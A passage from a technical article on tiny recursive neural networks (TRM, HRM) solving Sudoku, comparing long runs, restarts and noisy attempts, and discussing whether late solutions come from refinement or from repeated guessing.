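In the Sudoku versions below, n is 6, and the network runs this sequence three times per step. Each step therefore applies f 21 times, for a total of 42 layers. An output layer then scores every digit for every cell, and the highest-scoring digit fills the cell.

During training, each step starts from the z and y that the previous step produced, and the loss compares the answer after every step with the solution. So TRM learns to improve whatever state it starts from. As in HRM-Agent, training doesn't directly reward a step for producing a state that is useful to later steps.

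The grid that TRM decodes after each step serves as the plan here, although it isn't a sequence of actions. The network's own output layer produces the grid from the state, so no probe is needed. An earlier grid can influence a later one because y feeds into the next updates of z. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites an earlier conjecture that y helps because it gives the network access to earlier steps.

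In Sudoku, an abandoned plan is a wrong grid that the network no longer holds. Every successful run on a given puzzle ends with the same answer, as in the mazes with a single route, so an abandoned grid can affect only whether the network succeeds and how long it takes.

### Running for 512 steps instead of 16

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on the same 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and let them continue to step 512 without changing the weights or the input. One model uses attention to pass information between cells, while the other, the MLP model, uses a fixed learned mixture of all the cells.

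| | Attention model | MLP model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Solved by step 512 | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Unsolved at step 16 but solved later | 283 of 408 | 175 of 256 |
| Median step of these late solutions | 62 | 43 |
| Middle half of late solutions | steps 33 to 130 | steps 28 to 100 |
| Solved puzzles that later lost the solution | 16 of 875 | 0 of 919 |

All 16 puzzles that went from solved to unsolved were solved again by step 512. In a third network, an attention model from a separate training run, the share of puzzles solved rose from 52.1% to 72.6%. It later solved only 43% of the puzzles it had failed early on, compared with more than two-thirds for the other two networks, so the benefit of running longer varies between networks of the same design.

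The puzzles that the attention model solved late had a lower median difficulty rating than those it solved by step 16. The dataset rates each puzzle by how often a conventional search program has to backtrack on it. The median was 27 for puzzles solved by step 16, 24 for late solutions and 20 for puzzles still unsolved at step 512. One might expect harder puzzles to take longer if the network worked through them steadily, but the rating measures difficulty for a very different solver.

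### The jump at the solving step

To see what happens when the solution appears, Krishna and colleagues measured how far a state s moves in one step, relative to its size:

δ(t) = ‖s(t) − s(t−1)‖ / ‖s(t−1)‖

In the attention model's late runs, the median change in the answer state (called the high-level state in the paper) was 0.878 at the step that first reached the solution, up from 0.238 one step earlier. In 99.3% of late runs, this was the largest change in the answer state so far. The network had often changed its grid before without solving the puzzle, but those steps moved the answer state much less. After the solution, the changes quickly shrank to less than a tenth of their size at the solving step.

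The MLP model made a similar jump. Its working state moved about as much in the last eight steps before the solution as in the previous eight, so its overall movement did not indicate that a solution was near.

The jump's size can't establish that a fresh computation replaced the old one, even though it appears to have done so, because the size of a change doesn't determine how much of the old state is preserved. A rule that replaces a state s with −s produces a relative change of 2 but loses nothing, since applying the rule again restores s. A rule that replaces every state with the same fixed value c erases everything, yet the relative change is only about 0.01 if the state was already within 1% of c.

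Someone solving a Sudoku on paper could produce either kind of jump. One person may spend an hour pencilling in possible digits, then make a deduction that settles forty cells within a minute, which depends on all those notes. Another may rub everything out and make a luckier first guess. An observer who saw only the filled cells would find it hard to tell the two apart.

Much of the old state may also survive the jump. If the state's length stays the same, a relative change of 0.878 turns it by about 52 degrees. Replacing it with an unrelated state of equal length would turn it by about 90 degrees, a relative change of 1.41. Some of the remaining similarity may come from the puzzle's given digits, which any state for that puzzle probably represents. Comparing the jump with the distance between two separate runs on the same puzzle would show how much similarity to expect without reuse.

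### How small disturbances grow

Krishna and colleagues also tested how sensitive later states are to earlier ones. They shifted a state by one ten-thousandth of its size and followed the original and shifted runs for 16 steps. They tried shifts in the direction the state was already moving, in the direction where the next step would enlarge the shift most, and in random directions.

Before the network had found a solution, shifts in every direction grew until the distance between the two runs was comparable to the size of the state. In the MLP model, the gap grew by an average of 68% per step, reaching roughly 4,000 times its initial size, or 0.4 times the size of the state.

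After the solution, the result depended on the direction. The table gives the median gap as a multiple of the initial shift.

| Shift in a solved state | After 1 step | After 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model, direction of movement | 0.38 | 0.012 |
| Attention model, fastest-growing direction | 24.4 | 0.10 |
| MLP model, direction of movement | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| MLP model, fastest-growing direction | 6.6 | 1.91 |

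The attention model's solved states recover even from shifts that grow sharply at first. For the MLP model's fastest-growing direction, the uncertainty range is 0.87 to 2.74, so it isn't clear whether the shift has begun to die out after 16 steps.

The growth before the solution shows that the later state depends on the earlier one, but it isn't evidence that the later state keeps the earlier one's content. For example, if two numbers between 0 and 1 start 0.0001 apart, and each is doubled at every step with its whole part dropped, they are about 0.41 apart after 12 steps. But each doubling also removes a number's first binary digit. After 12 steps, none of the digits that someone would have seen by reading the original number to three decimal places remain, and the result depends entirely on finer digits that this reading would have missed.

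An unfinished TRM run could work like this, showing dependence without resemblance. It could also preserve a good deal. The measurements might miss this because they compare states rather than grids, and two runs could agree on most cells while their states drift apart in other respects. It would be more informative to count the blank cells on which the shifted and original runs still agree, and compare that with the agreement between unrelated runs.

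### Wrong answers that hold the network

Ren and Liu found a similar pattern of late success in HRM. On a typical late puzzle, the error falls quickly at first, stays flat for many steps, then drops to zero almost at once. The average error over all test puzzles falls smoothly, which can look like gradual improvement even if most individual runs improve suddenly.

They attribute the flat stretch to wrong fixed points. For one late puzzle, they started HRM from many points on a plane through its state space that contained both a correct and a wrong fixed point. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two steps when it started closer to the correct fixed point, but when it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and varying number of steps, or permanently. They found this pattern throughout the late successes.

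To see what distinguishes the wrong fixed point, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box of the decoded grid. Two 5s in the same row count as one conflict. The wrong fixed point had slightly fewer conflicts than its surroundings. On the straight path from there to the solution, conflicts first increased and then fell to zero. A network that moved only towards fewer conflicts would therefore stay at the wrong fixed point, though Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimises this count.

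They conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning, because most steps make no substantial progress and HRM needs only one or two steps from a good starting state. But this doesn't show that the earlier steps did nothing, since they may have moved HRM to a state from which it could finish quickly.

TRM seems to behave similarly. Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, separated its activations into individual features and found that TRM forms hypotheses early. The features then settle into nearly repeating patterns that mostly stabilise the answer rather than refine it. Runs diverge within the first few steps and descend into different minima depending on their starting state. Failed runs level off at stable attractors with high error.

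In some runs that Sghaier and colleagues followed, TRM stayed in one region of its state space while the share of correct cells held steady, then moved to another region and solved the puzzle. Failed runs kept oscillating within a bounded region.

A network's state can keep changing while its error stays flat. In the attention model that Krishna and colleagues studied, the working states of late solvers were still changing by a median of 76% per step at step 16, compared with 2.5% for puzzles already solved. These runs had not exactly reached a wrong fixed point, because a deterministic network could never leave one. The states of runs that remained unsolved were also still changing substantially at step 512.

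Two runs can likewise move far apart while both stay in the region of wrong answers. Sghaier and colleagues ran TRM 100 times on one failed puzzle, adding random noise at every step. Eight runs escaped and solved the puzzle, while the other 92 stayed in the same wrong region. It may be almost impossible to predict which starting states lead to escape. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) maps basins, the sets of starting states that lead to the same end state. On hard problems the boundaries between basins are fractal, meaning that starting states with different outcomes are intermingled even at very fine scales.

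### Refinement or repeated attempts

A late solution can't come from recomputation in the strict sense used here. TRM receives the same puzzle at every step and normally uses no random numbers. If k steps were enough to erase every effect of the starting state, running k steps from s(0) and from s(1) would give the same result. Then s(k) would equal s(k+1), and the state would never change again. A network that first reaches the solution at step 62 was still changing then, so the preceding 61 steps had not erased the influence of its starting state. The remaining question is whether the carried state supplies partial results or only a different starting point for another attempt.

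On the refinement reading, a wrong grid is one the network hasn't finished improving. TRM is trained to improve an inherited state at each step, and there is evidence that failed states contain useful information. In the second attention model, Krishna and colleagues found that choosing the top digit for each cell solved 531 puzzles at step 16. When they instead kept the four highest-scoring digits for each blank and used a search program to look for a legal grid among them, they solved 754. In 223 of the 469 failures, then, the network had narrowed every blank to four digits that included the right one. Such a network could plausibly need only a few more eliminations before many cells became correct at once, so gradual refinement would end in a sudden jump.

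Some of that narrowing is easy, however, because the given digits immediately exclude many options. A fresh run might recover the same information within a few steps. Keeping only three digits for each blank barely increased the number of puzzles solved, and the experiment did not test whether the network later used the surviving options in the puzzles it had failed.

On the repeated-attempts reading, the wandering state acts like a random seed, and each new position is another chance to enter the region from which the solution follows quickly. This explains the flat error, the lack of a run-up before the jump, and the quick solutions from good starts. It also fits the rapid growth of small disturbances, which would soon make successive attempts nearly unrelated.

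The timing of the late solutions doesn't favour either reading. If the attention model had the same chance of solving any remaining puzzle at each step after 16, a median of 62 would imply a chance of about 1.5% per step. The middle half of late solutions would fall between steps 35 and 108, not far from the observed 33 to 130. But fewer than one of the 408 puzzles would remain unsolved at step 512, whereas 125 did, so the chance must differ greatly between puzzles or change during a run. Refinement could produce the same spread if some puzzles needed much more work than others.

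The network might also combine the two. It could keep track of which digits it had ruled out and change only its guesses about the rest. That would be revision in the sense used here, even if most of the visible grid changed at each attempt.

### Continuing compared with restarting

The continue-or-restart test would measure the effect of the carried state. Of the 408 puzzles that the attention model had not solved by step 16, it solved 68 (17%) in the next 16 steps. The experimenter would restart the same 408 puzzles from new starting states and run the model for 16 steps. If it again solved about 17%, the earlier steps gave no overall advantage. A lower figure would mean that the carried state helped, and a higher one that it hurt.

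No one appears to have published this test on late solutions. Krishna and colleagues continued each run from the state it had reached, so their curves include no restarted runs for comparison.

Relabelling the digits, for example by exchanging all the 3s and 7s, gives the network an equivalent puzzle. The network can then restart from its usual state, which is like those in training, but it takes a different path from the failed run because it treats the digits as unrelated symbols. With nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and a majority vote among the runs that halted, Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. The new attempts therefore solved at least 40% of the puzzles that the first attempt had missed. Ren and Liu did not compare this with one run of the same total length.

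The closest comparison at equal compute comes from Sghaier and colleagues, who tested one TRM run of 1,600 steps against 100 noisy runs of 16 steps each, using the network's own estimate of correctness to choose among the 100 answers.

| Test puzzles | One run, 16 steps | One run, 1,600 steps | 100 noisy runs, 16 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed validation set | 81.2% | 83.4% | 94.6% |
| Sudoku in the final test set (15 puzzles) | 46.7% | 60.0% | 93.3% |

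Most of the gain seems to come from changing the start, although noise at every step isn't the same as a restart. In another test with 25 runs per puzzle, noise at the start alone gave 89.6%, compared with 91.8% for noise at every step. Noise only in the second half gave 85.6%, perhaps partly because it left less time to finish.

For this network, many short attempts were a much better use of 1,600 steps than one long run. Late solvers may still have benefited from their earlier steps, because a trapped run wastes all its steps, and enough trapped runs can outweigh any benefit that other runs get from their carried state. Restarting each failed puzzle once would allow a fair comparison between continuing and restarting.

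*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from continuing a run. On a large set of hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 86.0% normally and 98.2% when run for 6,400 steps. Noisy runs reached 98.3%. Both higher figures assume a checker that recognises a correct grid whenever one appears. The advantage of fresh attempts therefore depends on the puzzles and the trained network.

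Huang and colleagues suggest that when a puzzle has both a correct and a wrong attractor, new starts improve the chance of reaching the correct one, while extra steps help mainly once the state is close enough to be drawn to it. In their networks, several starts helped only when each run had at least about four steps. On Sudoku, their best network solved 93.0% of puzzles with one run of 64 steps and 99.8% with 128 such runs, which took 128 times as much computation. On a smaller Sudoku set, one run of 1,024 steps solved 96.1%, and 128 runs of 64 steps solved 97.9% with eight times as much computation.

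Some puzzles remained unsolved after both long runs and noise. For these, Shi and colleagues restarted TRM from its usual state with an altered puzzle. One method adds a tentative digit in a cell where the failed run's two best options had similar scores. Another restates the puzzle in an equivalent form, for example by relabelling. On the same network, adding tentative digits raised the share solved from 87.85% to 99.92%, while restating the puzzle raised it to 98.83%, using somewhat less computation.

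The network starts from a fresh state in both cases, but the tentative digits carry information from the failed run into the new input. The higher score suggests that this information was useful, at least to an outside program that decides what to try next. Adding the same number of digits in randomly chosen cells would show how much of the gain comes from the failed run and how much from having extra digits.

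Testing whether the network keeps parts of a wrong grid requires puzzles with several solutions. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and tested it on boards that mostly allowed several completions. On 10 by 10 boards, its noisy runs found on average 77% of the valid completions, so the network can reach different solutions from the same input. An experimenter could take two failed runs on the same board with different arrangements of queens, continue both, and count how many queens from each arrangement remain in the solution it reaches.
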